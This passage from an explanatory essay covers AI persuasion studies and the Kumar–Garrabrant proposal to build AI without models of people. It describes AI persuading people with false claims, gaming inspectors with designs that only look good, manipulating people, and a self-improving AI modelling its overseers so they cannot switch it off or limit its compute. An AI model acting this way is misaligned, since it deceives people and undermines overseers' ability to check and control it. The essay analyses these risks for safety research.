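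Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend more on the listener did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. These were appealing to the person's moral values and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. The results fit the trouble digital twins had in capturing what sets one person apart.

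A model of people in general did help. The researchers trained a network on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then had the persuading model generate at least 12 replies and send the one with the highest estimate. This raised persuasiveness by 2.32 points for openly available models and made a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one. The network closely resembles the custom module in premise 4, except that people designed it. It also led the models to state more facts, so it may mainly have learned that facts persuade people.

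Neither study rules out that the models adapted to the person during the conversation. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written in advance. Some of the difference may come from GPT-4o answering the person's objections, but a conversation can also include many more facts.

There is another reason to take modelling the individual seriously. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) suggest that making many claims may work partly because it raises the chance that one of them will convince this particular person. An AI that knew which claim that was could leave out the other 36. For now, AI can succeed much as Deep Blue did against Kasparov, by doing a great deal very fast with only a rough idea of the person it is dealing with.

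People were also poor judges of the AI and of each other. In the 2026 study, listeners' beliefs about whether their partner had lied were almost unrelated to how often the partner's claims were false, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. An AI can therefore gain an advantage over people who can't tell when it is wrong, even if it understands them only crudely.

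### Building AI without models of people

People could also try to keep their advantage by limiting what an AI knows about them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) proposed that the field put more effort into advanced AI that works without modelling people at all. They meant this to supplement existing research, nearly all of which had AI learn from human preferences or approval.

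One of their reasons is that people could check such an AI's work more independently. For example, an AI might design a city's transport system, which people would inspect before anyone built it. If the AI knows only about transport, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have found a design that looks good to the inspectors but works badly. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

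The problem remains even if the AI knows nothing about the inspectors. Developers who reject bad-looking designs and fix the system each time will gradually favour systems whose faults they don't notice. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker, because it acts only when someone inspects a design, whereas an AI with a model of people could test every idea against that model.

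Their other main reason is manipulation. Hiding an intention or talking someone out of a decision is far easier with a good model of human psychology. They think a system that models people accurately is only a small step from one that uses the model to manipulate them, so a programming error could turn one into the other. An error would probably have less terrible results in an AI that cared only about puzzles than in one that represented what people love and fear. They also worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

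Proponents of avoiding AI that models people admit that the proposal has serious difficulties. People want AI to do things for them, and it is hard to specify a useful task so completely that the AI needn't work out what they meant. An AI that could prove theorems or build things atom by atom would not automatically produce a good future. And AI that models people might perform better, so developers who avoided it could fall behind.

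Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, raised a further objection when discussing the proposal with Garrabrant. People may want to oversee how an AI thinks as well as what it produces. But an AI trained to satisfy human overseers will probably learn about them, so keeping it ignorant would mean giving up that kind of oversight. Shah thinks such oversight could make AI much safer, and that people are much less likely to succeed with AI that hardly models them. He would still rather see AI systems do physics and engineering than sales and marketing.

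Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks, and that far fewer researchers were working on the first. This is a reasonable argument for some research on AI without human models, but it doesn't show that such AI could do enough useful work to replace AI that has them. The leading systems built since then do have human models, because they all start by learning from human writing.

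### Whether the ignorance would last

Even an AI that began with no model of people might learn about them if it could improve itself. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that tasks reveal something about whoever set them. For example, a transport system has seats sized for human bodies and runs less often at night, when most people sleep. Even abstract puzzles show what their designers found interesting or difficult. An AI that read its own code to improve it would also find variable names, comments and mistakes that people had left there.

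The AI would also learn something from inspections, but not much if the inspectors only approved or rejected each design. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, so the AI would learn no more than 1,000 bits from a thousand verdicts, about as much as a couple of paragraphs of English contain. It would learn much more from written reasons for each rejection, or from any access to the internet.

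The AI would also need a reason to learn from these clues. An AI that only proved theorems and never considered its own future would gain little from knowing that people sleep at night. But if an AI could make plans in the wider world, and people could switch it off or refuse it more computing power, predicting people would help it achieve almost any goal. Self-improvement would make such a reason more likely, because an AI looking for what limited its performance might find that people's decisions did.

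Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in computer-generated virtual worlds, where it would be much less likely to develop models of people than if it learned from human text and video. That could keep an AI ignorant of people while it stayed in such a world and did narrow tasks. To keep it ignorant after giving it broad goals and letting it act among them, people would have to control what it could read and how it changed itself, and understand it well enough to notice if it had begun to model them.
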